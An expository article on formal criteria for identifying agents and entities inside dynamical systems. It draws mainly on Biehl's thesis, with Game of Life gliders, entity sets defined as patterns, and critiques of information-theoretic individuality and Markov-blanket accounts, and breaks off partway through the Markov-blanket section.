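# Formal criteria for what counts as an agent within a dynamical system

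## What does it mean to find an agent inside a dynamical system?

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule, such as planets moving under gravity, chemicals spreading in a dish, or a grid of cells on a computer screen. An agent is a thing that acts, such as a bacterium swimming towards sugar or a person crossing a road. Agents exist inside dynamical systems and are made of the same stuff as their surroundings. Researchers in artificial life, which studies the general principles of life through simulations and other artificial systems, have tried to state mathematically which parts of a system are agents and which are not. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hertfordshire, gives the most explicit account of what such a statement has to allow.

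### The puzzle

We ordinarily believe both that the laws of physics determine everything that happens and that agents make things happen. These beliefs conflict, because if the laws determined an event, it seems that no agent made it happen. Randomness in the laws does not resolve the conflict. If the laws fix only the probabilities of events, the rest is left to chance, and chance is not the agent's doing either.

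A region of space with a person in it plainly differs from one without, even though the same laws hold in both. For example, Biehl notes that regions without humans or other agents are usually far less dangerous. So even someone who denies that people "really" make things happen has to explain what distinguishes the regions with people in them. Biehl asks what this difference is, which is a more tractable question than whether people really make things happen, and he doesn't look for a gap in the laws. He works in simple artificial universes with exact rules, so that an account of agents must actually be compatible with the laws rather than just seem to be.

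### Variables, histories and patterns

A very small universe is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Take three cells in a row, each white (0) or black (1), and watch them at three moments. At every step each cell takes the colour that its left-hand neighbour had a moment before. The first cell has no left-hand neighbour, so it copies the third. If the row starts as black, white, white, this happens:

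| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Time 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Time 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the nine places in the table is a random variable, a slot that exists in every history but can hold different values in different histories. $X_{2,1}$ is the slot for cell 2 at time 1. Its value here is 1, but it would have been 0 if the row had started all white. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction between a slot and its value.

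The row is a multivariate Markov chain: a system of several variables whose joint state at one step fixes the probabilities of the next joint state. Earlier states add nothing once the present one is known. With $x_t$ for the state of the whole row at time $t$,

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_0, \dots, x_t) = p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t).$$

In the example these probabilities are all 0 or 1. Suppose instead that each cell miscopies one time in ten, independently of the others. Then 010 follows 100 with probability $0.9^3$, about 0.73, and each of the other seven rows has a smaller chance. The variables that make up the state, here the three cells, are the system's degrees of freedom, and the full list of probabilities of moving from one state to another is its transition matrix. The puzzle can now be stated exactly. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) notes that the transition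 matrix completely determines the dynamics, which seems to rule out anything inside the chain that acts.

A trajectory gives a value for every variable at every time. There are $2^9 = 512$ ways to fill in the table. The noiseless rule permits eight of them, one for each starting row.

A spatiotemporal pattern is less than a whole history. It is a fixed assignment of values to some chosen variables at some chosen times, for instance

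$$\{X_{1,0}=1,\; X_{2,1}=1,\; X_{3,2}=1\},$$

which describes a black cell moving to the right. The pattern leaves the other six slots open, so it occurs in every trajectory that has these three values. Four of the eight permitted trajectories do, and if all starting rows are equally likely, the pattern has probability one half. Since each slot can be 0, 1 or unspecified, even this toy contains $3^9 = 19{,}683$ patterns, counting the empty one. Hardly any of them look like things. "Cell 3 is white at time 0 and cell 1 is black at time 2" is a perfectly good pattern and an unlikely candidate for an agent.

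Patterns join assignments with "and", never with "or". Given two cells, the condition "both have the same colour" holds in the histories 00 and 11, but no single pattern picks out exactly those two. Biehl keeps this restriction on purpose because he wants something that can occur within one history, as an animal does, and "both black or both white" would combine two patterns that contradict each other.

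### The glider and the block

The standard example in this literature is the Game of Life, which John Conway devised in 1970. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at the same time, using the same rule, based on their own state and their neighbours' states. Every cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. All other cells are dead at the next step. On a finite grid, the Game of Life is a multivariate Markov chain whose transition probabilities are all 0 or 1.

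The block is a square of four live cells. Each has three live neighbours, so it survives. No dead cell next to the square has more than two live neighbours, so no new cells come alive. A block stays where it is forever if nothing disturbs it.

The glider has five live cells. In a three-by-three square, they can occupy the top middle, the right of the middle row, and the whole bottom row. The shape changes at each step, and after four steps the original arrangement reappears one cell down and one cell to the right. After eight steps the glider shares no live cells with its starting position, but people who watch it still describe it as one glider that has moved. Drawn with time as an extra dimension, the block is an upright column and the glider is a slanting one.

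Conway's rule contains no term for gliders and applies in the same way to a glider's cells and to the empty cells beside it. This is the physical puzzle again, at a scale where one can check every step by hand. For Biehl, a glider is a useful example even if it isn't alive, because it shares features with organisms, such as changing the parts it consists of.

### Why a finite world

Biehl grants that the safest system in which to look for agents would be a model of the whole universe, or of the Earth with its atmosphere and the radiation it exchanges with space, since both certainly contain agents. But realistic models of either are continuous and involve quantum mechanics or relativity, so he picks finite Markov chains as the simplest class of systems that one cannot easily dismiss.

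He wants a simple class of systems because the clash between law and action already appears there, and he sees no reason to use more complicated physics until the simple case proves insufficient. He does not assume energy, and would count it as a discovery if agents turned out to need something like it. He makes the chains finite mainly because artificial life researchers are very interested in computer simulations, which are finite and discrete whatever they simulate.

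The class also includes models of physical systems. Physicists have used cellular automata for this purpose, and a chain can approximate a set of moving particles if its variables stand for their positions and momenta. Biehl also includes "driven" chains, in which some variables represent an outside influence such as sunlight. These cover simulations of chemicals that react and diffuse. In some of these simulations, the chemicals form spots that move and interact in a rather lifelike way.

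The choice of finite chains is risky because continuous and quantum systems come in only by approximation, and an approximation might lose the property that agents depend on. Biehl writes that the project is "destined to fail" if a useful notion of agents is impossible in finite chains, and he regards the question as undecided. A definition that works in a finite chain would show that uniform laws do not by themselves exclude agents, but a failure would leave open whether finiteness was the cause.

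### The usual model and its starting point

Most formal work on agents begins a step later, with the agent already in hand. It uses the perception-action loop, an idea that Biehl traces back at least to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll in 1920. In its modern form the loop has two random variables at each time: $M_t$, the agent's internal state or memory, and $E_t$, the state of the environment. Each influences the other's next value:

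$$p(m_{t+1}, e_{t+1} \mid m_t, e_t) = p(m_{t+1} \mid m_t, e_t)\; p(e_{t+1} \mid m_t, e_t).$$

These probabilities already determine the agent's perceptions and actions. Two environment states $e$ and $e'$ count as the same perception if swapping them never changes the probabilities of the agent's next memory state, that is, if $p(m_{t+1} \mid m_t, e) = p(m_{t+1} \mid m_t, e')$ for all $m_t$ and $m_{t+1}$. Likewise, two memory states count as the same action if they have the same effect on the environment.

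Suppose a thermostat responds only to whether a room is below 20 degrees. Then all temperatures below 20 are one perception and all others are a second. If the thermostat also counts how often it has switched, and the count doesn't affect the room, then memory states that differ only in the count are the same action. Biehl proves that adding such perceptions and actions to the loop as separate variables leaves the joint probabilities of memory and environment unchanged, so they only describe an influence that was already there.

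The loop has been a productive model for studying learning and autonomy, and it includes the decision problems of reinforcement learning as special cases. It cannot be used to find an agent, because whoever writes down $M_t$ has already chosen which variable is the agent. That choice holds at every time step and in every trajectory. This is reasonable enough for a robot on a laboratory bench, but on a Game of Life grid it is hard to see which cells $M_t$ would be, and in a history where every cell is dead there is no glider for it to describe. Doubts have also come from within reinforcement learning. Orseau and Ring argued in 2012 that in a realistic setting the environment can overwrite an agent's memory, so there is ultimately a single memory that contains the agent's data.

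The loop is still important as a test case for general definitions of perception. Biehl and Polani point out that it is itself a multivariate Markov chain, so a general definition should reduce to the familiar one when applied to the loop.

### A working definition

Finding an agent in a dynamical system, rather than assuming one, requires a criterion for what counts as an agent. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reviewed the definitions then current in cognitive science and robotics and found that most relied on terms as unclear as "agent" itself. For example, a well-known textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, but this doesn't explain what perceiving and acting are. They concluded that the definitions share the idea of a system "doing something by itself according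 to certain goals or norms" in a specific environment. From this they drew three conditions for agency, which they hold to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

The condition of *individuality* requires a system "capable of defining its own identity as an individual" and so of distinguishing itself from its surroundings. The word "own" excludes collections that only an observer groups together, such as a desk, a lamp and a pen seen as a workplace. If agents needed an observer to distinguish them from their surroundings, that observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end.

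*Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be an active source of what goes on between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues tried two ways of making this precise and gave up both. Energy will not do, because a bird that lets the wind carry it is acting while spending almost none. Nor will statistical influence: a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it have nearly the same trajectory, and only the first is doing something. They settled on a weaker idea, modulation. Let $S$ be the state of the system, $E$ that of the environment, and $Q$ the conditions under which the two interact:

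$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S).$$

Unlike the first two equations, the third treats the system and environment differently. Here $p$ stands for some of the conditions in $Q$, and during an interval $T$ the system's own state changes them, which the environment typically does not do. For example, the diver's leg muscles change the condition from "standing on rock" to "in free fall". A system satisfies asymmetry if it can modulate some conditions in this way at least some of the time.

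*Normativity* requires the system to regulate the interaction according to a norm that comes from the system itself, not from someone judging it. A norm is something a system can fail to meet, as a bacterium can fail to reach food. The law of gravity is not a norm for planets, because they cannot fail to follow it.

Barandiaran and colleagues try the conditions on five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
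|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The verdicts are sensible, but they rest more on judgement than on the equations. Barandiaran and colleagues count the tremor as passing the asymmetry test because the person is the energetic and dynamic source of the movement, a reason close to the pair of ideas they had just set aside. They also call their account of modulation incomplete. The conditions clearly specify what a formal definition has to capture, but they are not yet a procedure that one could run on a grid of cells.

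Biehl adapts the common core to his chains. His working definition of an agent is "a distinguished entity contained within a strictly larger system" that exhibits perception, action and goal-directedness. "Strictly larger" means that the agent is never the whole system at any moment of its existence. Biehl adds perception, which is not among the three conditions, on the grounds that it is a very common requirement elsewhere, and he suggests that the word "interactional" implies it. This argument is weak, although the equation for $dS/dt$ does let the environment affect the system.

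Biehl's other requirements are weaker. An agent can have any goals, whether or not they serve its survival, and it need not draw its own boundary. It is enough that a pattern counts as one thing under a formal criterion applied to the system's dynamics. Someone who accepts the regress argument might object that this brings back an observer, namely the person who picks the criterion. Biehl can answer that the same criterion applies to the whole system and that nobody has to point out the organisms beforehand.

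### Entities before agents

The working definition makes every agent an entity but allows for many entities that are not agents. A soap bubble, for example, is surely an entity, but it has no goals. Finding agents therefore takes two stages. The first identifies which patterns in a system are entities, which together form the entity set. The second identifies which of those entities perceive, act and have goals.

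It is hard to avoid having to identify an individual before asking about its actions or goals. Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition of their other two conditions, since without an individual there is nothing to ascribe an action or a norm to. Biehl adds that goals are presumably visible only in a series of perceptions and actions, and a series belongs to one agent only if the thing at its start is the same thing as at its end. When two gliders collide and one comes out, we have to decide whether it is an old glider on a new course or a new glider before we can ask what its goal was.

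Admitting too many entities at the first stage does less harm than admitting too few, because the later tests for action and goals can reject soap bubbles but can't restore bacteria that were left out. Biehl therefore judges a definition of entities by what it rules out. He derives three criteria from gliders and similar structures: the definition must allow entities to have parts, to move from one set of variables to another, and to differ between trajectories.

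## Which properties must a definition of an entity allow?

Biehl derives all three criteria from one rule, which he calls the non-preclusion argument. It has four steps:

1. Every agent is an entity.
2. Some known agent has a certain property.
3. A proposed definition implies that no entity can have this property.
4. Under that definition the known agent would not be an entity, which contradicts step 1. So we must reject the definition.

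Biehl illustrates this with colours. If there is a green agent somewhere, then a definition that makes all entities blue is wrong.

The example of a green agent shows that a definition must allow green entities, but not that every entity is green. If we required every entity to have every property that some agent has, each would have to swim, fly and grow roots, and we would probably find no entities. So although Biehl says that a definition must allow movement, a block that sits in the same four cells forever can still be an entity.

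Every property of every known agent gives a further condition of this kind, so the list of criteria is open-ended. Biehl works through three of them and describes his arguments as heuristic rather than rigorous.

### Entity sets

The rule needs a precise idea of what a definition of entities is. For Biehl, it is anything that selects some of a system's patterns. Let $V$ be the set of all slots in the system, meaning every variable at every time. Let $A$ be any part of $V$, and let $\mathcal{X}_A$ be the collection of all ways to fill the slots in $A$ with values. One such filling, $x_A$, is a pattern. An entity set $\mathfrak{E}$ is then any collection of patterns:

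$$\mathfrak{E} \subseteq \bigcup_{A \subseteq V} \mathcal{X}_A.$$

The alternative, which Biehl thinks much of the literature uses without saying so, is to treat an entity as a set of slots with no values attached:

$$\mathfrak{E} \subseteq 2^V,$$

where $2^V$ is the collection of all subsets of $V$. In the three-cell universe, "cell 2 at times 0, 1 and 2" is a set of slots, and it exists in every history. "Cell 2 is black at times 0, 1 and 2" is a pattern, and it occurs in some histories and not in others. The perception-action loop belongs with the sets of slots, since its agent is the sequence $M_0, M_1, M_2$ and so on, whatever values these take.

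### Having several parts

Let the time-slice $A_t$ be the set of slots in $A$ at time $t$. A pattern $x_A$ is spatially composite if some time-slice contains more than one slot ($|A_t| > 1$ for some $t$). It is temporally composite if more than one of its time-slices is non-empty. An entity set satisfies *compositionality* if it contains a composite pattern.

The glider is composite in both ways. It needs five live cells in a particular arrangement, and one live cell alone would die at the next step. It also lasts, and we call it the same glider from one step to the next. Biehl finds the same in more lifelike simulations. A chemical spot consists of concentrations over a whole area, not at a single point. In a simulation by Schmickl and colleagues, cell-like clusters form out of multiple moving particles, each with two coordinates and a heading.

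This criterion, as Biehl words it, excludes very little. A definition can meet it by allowing a single pattern that covers one cell at two moments, even if it forbids all spatially extended entities. Biehl's argument supports a stronger criterion, because gliders and organisms have parts in space as well as in time. A better criterion would require a definition to allow at least one entity with parts in both.

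### Changing parts

A pattern traverses degrees of freedom if it occupies different variables at different times. Write $c_t(A)$ for the set of variables, here cells of the grid, that the pattern occupies at time $t$. Then $x_A$ traverses degrees of freedom if there are two times $t \neq s$ with

$$c_t(A) \neq c_s(A).$$

An entity set satisfies the criterion if it contains at least one such pattern.

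With grid cells numbered by row and column, a glider might start with live cells at (1,2), (2,3), (3,1), (3,2) and (3,3). Four steps later its live cells are (2,3), (3,4), (4,2), (4,3) and (4,4), and only (2,3) is among the cells it started with. A block at (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2) occupies the same four cells at every step, so it doesn't traverse the grid.

A block shouldn't count as traversing degrees of freedom. But suppose that it forms at time 3 and a passing glider destroys it at time 10. Its time-slice at time 12 is empty, which differs from the four cells it occupied earlier. Read literally, the formula therefore counts this block as traversing degrees of freedom, along with everything else that doesn't last for the whole history. Comparing only non-empty time-slices fixes this, and is surely what Biehl intends, since he describes traversal as keeping one's identity while exchanging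 parts.

The corrected formula is still slightly too broad. It requires only that the two sets of cells differ, so a pattern that keeps its four cells and gains a fifth also counts, even though it has grown without exchanging any cells.

A deeper problem is that traversal depends on how we name the variables. In the three-cell universe, a black cell moves one place to the right at each step. We could rename the slots so that "cell 1" means the first cell at time 0, the second at time 1 and the third at time 2. The black cell would then stay in "cell 1" throughout, so the traversal would disappear even though the system had not changed.

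Biehl accepts this and says the definition could be strengthened, if necessary, by counting traversal only when no renaming removes it. He also explains why renaming often fails. Suppose a block occupies certain cells in one history, and a glider passes through the same cells in another. A renaming that keeps the glider in place must give the block's cells new names over time, so the block now moves. No renaming can keep both in place, because they share cells at one time and not at another. The three-cell universe need not have this conflict, since everything in it shifts to the right together. Biehl adds that people rarely rename the cells of a cellular automaton in practice, because doing so complicates the update rule, and he keeps the simple definition.

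### Differing from one history to another

The remaining criterion compares trajectories. Two patterns $x_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$ differ *in value* if they occupy the same slots ($A = B$) but have different values in at least one of them. They differ *in extent* if they occupy different sets of slots ($A \neq B$).

Gliders that differ in extent are easy to find. A glider can cross the top of the grid in one history and the bottom in another. A history where every cell is dead has no glider, and Biehl counts this as a difference in extent too.

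Gliders that differ only in value are harder to find. Biehl gives a pair, taken from a study of the glider by Randall Beer, in which the centre cell and the cell just below it have exchanged values. With 1 for live and 0 for dead, one such pair is:

| | Glider A | Glider B |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| Middle row | 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 |
| Bottom row | 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 |

Glider A is heading down and to the right, and glider B up and to the right. Whether they occupy the same cells depends on which cells count as part of a glider, which Biehl calls a non-trivial question. He follows Beer in including a layer of dead cells around the live ones. If we include every dead cell that touches a live one, both gliders occupy the same 22 cells and differ in the values of two of them. If only live cells belonged to a glider, A and B would differ in extent, and no two gliders could ever differ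 in value alone, because every cell they occupied would have the value 1.

The gliders fill the same cells for only a single moment. One step later they have moved apart into different cells, which also rules out any renaming that holds both gliders still.

For an entity set, write $\mathfrak{E}(x_V)$ for the entities that occur in the trajectory $x_V$. The set shows *counterfactual variation* if there are two trajectories with

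$$\mathfrak{E}(x_V) \neq \mathfrak{E}(\bar{x}_V).$$

The sign has to be "not equal", as in Biehl's verbal definition, because with an equals sign even an empty entity set would qualify. The variation is *in value only* when the entities in any two trajectories occupy the same sets of slots. Any other variation is *in extent*.

We can check this in the Game of Life by running the grid from two starting states. We can't rerun the real world, so Biehl argues from the symmetry of physical laws. If two identical aquariums each hold a different fish, the laws suggest that either fish could have been where the other one is. The water in one aquarium could then contain a fish in one place in one history and in a different place in another. This argument is persuasive, but it is an inference from physics rather than an observation.

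### What each criterion excludes

A set of slots can satisfy the first two criteria, because it can include many cells at one time and different cells at different times. The set $\{X_{1,0}, X_{2,1}, X_{3,2}\}$ follows the black cell in the history that starts with black, white, white. But the set is the same in every history, so if the row starts with white, black, white, the three slots all hold 0 and the black cell is somewhere else.

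So only counterfactual variation rules out sets of slots, because a set of slots can take different values in different histories but can't be present in one and absent from another. Biehl raises this objection against the perception-action loop and against Krakauer and colleagues' information-theoretic account of individuals, which lets the set of variables change over time but not between histories.

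The loop can still be translated into an entity set. Instead of treating the agent as the sequence of variables $M_t$, we can treat each possible history of these variables as one entity:

$$\mathfrak{E}^{PA} = \prod_{t \in T} \mathcal{M}_t,$$

where $T$ is the set of time steps and $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the set of values that $M_t$ can take. Every trajectory contains exactly one of these entities, and it always occupies the same slots, so the set varies in value only. It is also very permissive. If each $M_t$ were an independent roll of a die, every sequence of rolls would still count as an entity. Biehl keeps this entity set as a test case because it connects the older work on perception and action to his own.

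The most permissive entity set contains every pattern. It satisfies all three criteria because it includes composite patterns and moving ones, and because different trajectories contain different patterns. Biehl calls this the trivial solution and compares it to the philosophical view called unrestricted composition, which holds that any collection of things makes up a further thing. Half a glider and half of a distant block would then be one entity. Since even this set satisfies the criteria, they can rule out some definitions but aren't enough to choose one.

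| Candidate | Several parts | Changes variables over time | Differs between histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories of the loop's agent | in time | no | in value only |
| Sets of slots | yes | yes | no |
| All patterns | yes | yes | in value only |
| All gliders in the Game of Life | yes | yes | in extent |

The entry for all patterns follows from Biehl's definition. If all patterns are entities, the values in any set of slots form an entity in every history, so two histories can differ only in the values. If we drop a single non-empty pattern from the collection, some histories lack an entity in that pattern's slots while others have one, and the collection varies in extent.

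Biehl wants definitions of an entity to allow variation in extent as well as in value. Taken strictly, his definition implies that the collection of all patterns does not vary in extent, even though it includes every glider in every position and so excludes no possible agent. This happens because the definition describes the collection as a whole, while the non-preclusion argument is about whether particular agents belong to it. By that argument, the loop's fault is that all its entities are confined to one set of slots, so a glider anywhere else is not an entity. A test closer to the argument would require an entity set to contain entities that occupy different slots in different histories. The collection of all patterns passes this test, and the loop fails it.

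A definition that accepts every set of slots as an entity includes every glider's cells, but it cannot express the difference between a history in which a glider is present and one in which the same cells are empty. That is a good reason to prefer patterns, but it also slightly changes the case against sets of slots, which is now about what they can express rather than which agents they exclude.

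None of the three definitions uses the transition matrix. An entity set that satisfies them in the Game of Life would also satisfy them on a grid where an independent coin toss sets every cell at every step, even though nothing on such a grid persists except by luck. Biehl recognizes that dynamics matter, but he brings them in later, when he chooses among the patterns. He sets aside a measure of pattern complexity by Zenil and colleagues because it gives a pattern the same score under any laws, even though a pattern that is an agent in one system could be an arbitrary arrangement in another.

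### Starting from organisms instead of gliders

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016) give an earlier version of the argument in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*. They imagine a dynamical system that closely approximates the whole biosphere, including incoming solar radiation and outgoing radiation. Given the right starting state, runs of this model should contain things that correspond to bacteria, plants and animals. The task is to find a mathematical representation of these things inside the model.

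Suppose first that the model tracks particles. We list all the particles in a bacterium at some time and follow each of them. The bacterium's metabolism takes in some particles and expels others. After a while, we are following particles that have drifted into the surroundings, and the bacterium consists largely of particles that were not on the list.

If the model instead describes fields, with a variable for the strength of each field at each point in space, then following the same variables over time means watching a fixed region. When an animal moves out of that region, those variables describe the place it left and no longer describe the animal.

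In 2016, Biehl and colleagues listed metabolism, motility and counterfactual variation as three separate challenges, but did not include compositionality. Biehl's thesis combines metabolism and motility into a single criterion, degree-of-freedom traversal. This makes sense because the set of variables that make up an organism changes in both cases. Eating causes the change if the model's variables describe particles, and moving causes it if they describe places.

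To illustrate counterfactual variation, they imagine a biosphere whose continents lie in slightly different places. It could presumably still contain life, but the variables that belong to a bacterium in one history might not belong to any organism in another. They also connect the idea with choice, because an animal that can walk left or right, or eat an apple or a pear, will occupy different variables depending on what it does. They acknowledge that nobody can prove other histories of our biosphere would contain life, and rely on the success of physical models that treat different starting states in the same way.

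The earlier paper also raises a more worrying form of the renaming problem. Biehl and colleagues can't rule out a change of coordinates that would let us track an organism by following a fixed set of variables, though they know of none. If one existed, they would expect it to be related to any criterion that keeps readjusting to the organism's current parts. But such coordinates would have to work for every organism in every history, and the example of the block and the glider shows how easily the requirements for two entities can conflict.

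The biosphere is a better source of examples than the Game of Life in that no one doubts it contains organisms. But the model of the biosphere is imaginary, so no one can check its states as they can check the cells of a glider.

### Is the argument circular?

The second step of the non-preclusion argument requires a known agent. But the goal is to find out which things are agents, so the argument may seem circular.

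Biehl starts from examples of agents rather than a definition. He says no one can deny that humans are agents. Like many authors, he also counts bacteria and all other living organisms, but he notes that some disagree because they think bacteria cannot represent things. Readers who share this doubt can replace "living organism" with "human" throughout, and he expects the same or similar arguments to hold. They mostly do, since humans have parts, replace their molecules, walk around and could have been elsewhere.

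People often start with clear examples and look for a definition that fits them. They could tell that rivers and rain were water long before chemists could define it. This method would be viciously circular only if we needed the finished definition to recognise the first examples, and we can recognise a human without it.

An agreed example is much harder to find inside a finite Markov chain. Biehl says the glider is not necessarily even lifelike. The chemical spots are closer to organisms. Froese, Virgo and Ikegami report in *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) that their spots maintain themselves, move on their own and follow nutrient gradients much as foraging bacteria do. But they also ask whether the spots are "really a model of the phenomenon of life", and point out that the spots are capable only of behaviour based on their metabolism.

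The argument contains an analogy. Organisms are agents and change their parts, as gliders and spots do, so a definition for Markov chains should allow this. Gliders illustrate the property in a system with exact rules, but the reason for requiring it has to come from organisms. If someone showed that no agent in a finite chain resembles a glider in these respects, the criteria would lose their support for such chains.

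A mistaken example would do limited damage. Suppose that gliders have a property that no agent has. By insisting that a definition allow this property, we might reject a simpler definition and end up with a needlessly complicated theory and perhaps some superfluous entities. But we wouldn't exclude any agents, because the criteria never require an entity to have the property.

*Hybrid Life* (2022), an overview of work on biological, artificial and cognitive systems, observes that researchers often take agents for granted on the basis of folk psychology, the everyday explanation of behaviour by beliefs and wishes. It lists Biehl's work among the exceptions. This fits his definitions, which refer only to variables, values and probabilities, although the examples behind them still come from everyday judgement.

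Biehl describes two ways to check a definition against something other than the initial examples. One could model a beaker of chemicals and use the definition to predict the conditions under which an agent, such as a bacterium, would form. Reliable predictions would be empirical support for the definition. A simpler test would be to predict which simulated systems contain agents and see whether other researchers find the simulations convincing. He says that neither has happened with his definition and neither is likely soon.

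### Birth, death, growth and replication

Biehl writes that a definition should also allow for birth, death, growth and replication, but he leaves these for later work. The three criteria do not require that an entity be able to survive a disturbance.

Patterns can already represent three of the four phenomena without much trouble. An entity can begin at its first non-empty time-slice, grow through larger time-slices, and end at its last non-empty one. In the perception-action loop, the agent has no birth or death because $M_t$ exists at every time step. Adding these phenomena to the list would strengthen the case for patterns.

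Replication is more difficult. When a bacterium divides, we might say that one entity ends and two begin. In a remark on whether entities can overlap, Biehl instead describes a dividing cell as one entity that becomes two separate pieces in space. If this applied to every division, all of a bacterium's descendants would belong to a single entity, which is not how biologists count bacteria. An entity set could contain the individual cells, the whole lineage, or both, and each choice can satisfy all three criteria.

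## Can an entity be a fixed set of variables with a boundary?

Two well-known proposals identify entities with sets of variables instead of patterns. One looks for groups of variables whose current values predict their future values. The other, from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, looks for groups that a statistical boundary separates from everything else. Both include a procedure that can be run on data. Both have difficulty with gliders and organisms, which turn up in different places in different histories, because a set of variables is the same in every history.

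### Variables that predict their own future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, wanted a way to find biological individuals without deciding beforehand what they look like, as visitors surveying life on another planet would need to do. Even on Earth, a search for things that reproduce would miss most worker ants. Krakauer and colleagues instead define an individual as a group of variables that carries information from its past into its future. Under their definition, individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals, as bodies contain cells.

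The account uses two standard quantities. The entropy $H(X)$ measures how uncertain a variable $X$ is, in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. The mutual information $I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$ measures how much we learn about one variable from the other. $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ is the same quantity when we already know $Z$.

Now divide the variables at step $n$ into a system $S_n$ and an environment $E_n$. Together they give a certain amount of information about the system's next state, and we can split this amount in two ways:

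$$I(S_n, E_n; S_{n+1}) = \underbrace{I(S_{n+1}; S_n)}_{A^*} + \underbrace{I(S_{n+1}; E_n \mid S_n)}_{nC}$$

$$I(S_n, E_n; S_{n+1}) = I(S_{n+1}; E_n) + \underbrace{I(S_{n+1}; S_n \mid E_n)}_{A}$$

In the upper line, whatever can be predicted from the system's present state counts as the system's own contribution, which Krakauer and colleagues call autonomy, $A^*$. The rest is non-closure, $nC$, the information that flows in from the environment and could not have been predicted from the system's state. In the lower line, whatever can be predicted from the environment is credited to the environment, and the system's contribution, $A$, is only what its state adds to that prediction.

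The quantities can differ even when the system and the environment are one bit each. In the cases below, every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the present bits of the system and the environment are independent in every row except the last.

| How the system's next bit arises | $A^*$ | $nC$ | $A$ | $A^* - A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It copies the system's present bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It copies the environment's bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
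| It is 1 exactly when the two bits differ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| It copies the system's bit, which always equals the environment's | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Krakauer and colleagues expect an organism to have a high $A$, and a colony or community to have a high $A^* - A$. They call this difference non-trivial informational closure because it is large when a system shares information with its environment, but knowing the environment doesn't improve predictions made from the system's own current state, as in the last row.

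However, their description of communities does not match the formula. They expect $A^* - A$ to be high when individual and environment have "complex synergistic relationships". But they defined synergy earlier as the case where the two sides predict little separately and much together, as in the third row, where the difference is lowest. A high value indicates that the system mirrors its surroundings, which is nearly the opposite of synergy, though it may well be true of some communities.

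To find a boundary, Krakauer and colleagues start with a small system and add variables to it. If adding a variable raises autonomy and lowers non-closure, they take this as evidence that the variable belongs to the individual. In the third row, for example, if the environment's bit never changes during a history, including it raises $A^*$ from 0 to 2 bits and lowers $nC$ from 1 to 0, so both measures favour the larger system.

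Autonomy is a poor guide when used without non-closure, because neither $A^*$ nor $A$ can fall when the system grows. Two unconnected bits that each copy themselves have an $A^*$ of 1 each and 2 together. By this measure, two unrelated objects at opposite ends of a grid would make a better individual together than either does alone. Krakauer and colleagues reply, in effect, that adding a second animal's limbs is unlikely to improve our prediction of the first animal. This is correct, but their formula measures how well the enlarged system predicts its own future, which includes the future state of the added limbs, and the limbs' current state helps to predict that. Requiring non-closure to fall as well does block the merger of the two bits, because their non-closure is already zero and can't fall further.

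### Following a colour across the cells

This account can also be applied to things that move. In the three-cell universe, each cell copies its left-hand neighbour. Suppose that all eight starting rows are equally likely. If we take cell 2 as the system at every step, its autonomy is 0 and its non-closure is 1 bit, because cell 2 always gets its colour from cell 1. If we take cell 1 at time 0, cell 2 at time 1 and cell 3 at time 2, autonomy is 1 bit and non-closure is 0. The set of slots that follows a moving colour therefore scores better than the fixed cell.

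Biehl reads the account this way and accepts that it lets an individual occupy different variables at different times. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) provisionally marks the account as unable to handle turnover because, on his reading, it compares the same set of variables from one step to the next. The formulas support Biehl's reading, since they require only that some system exists at each step, and $S_{n+1}$ need not consist of the same cells as $S_n$. The search for a boundary supports Doubrovinski's, since it adds variables to a single list and keeps that list over time.

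On either reading, the set must be the same in every history, which is why Biehl says the account excludes some structures. The slanting set has the same autonomy whether the row starts with a black cell or is white throughout, because the measure averages over all eight histories. Averaging also has an odd effect on a cell that is black in every possible history. The cell persists perfectly, but its entropy is 0, so its autonomy is 0 too.

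The account also has to start with good variables. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for choosing what to measure or over what time scale, and they hope the search itself will favour some choices over others.

### A boundary made of conditional independence

When non-closure is zero, the system's present state tells us everything the present can tell us about its next one, and the environment adds nothing. A Markov blanket applies a similar idea to the boundary between an inside and an outside. Write $\lambda$ for the variables inside, $\psi$ for those outside and $b$ for the ones between. Then $b$ is a Markov blanket if

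$$p(\psi, \lambda \mid b) = p(\psi \mid b)\; p(\lambda \mid b).$$

The inside and the outside may be strongly correlated, but once we know the state of the blanket, learning the state of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Suppose the outside is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the blanket copies it correctly nine times in ten, and the inside copies the blanket correctly nine times in ten. If the outside is 1, the inside is 1 with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. If we also know that the blanket is 1, the probability is 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 even if the outside turns out to be 0.

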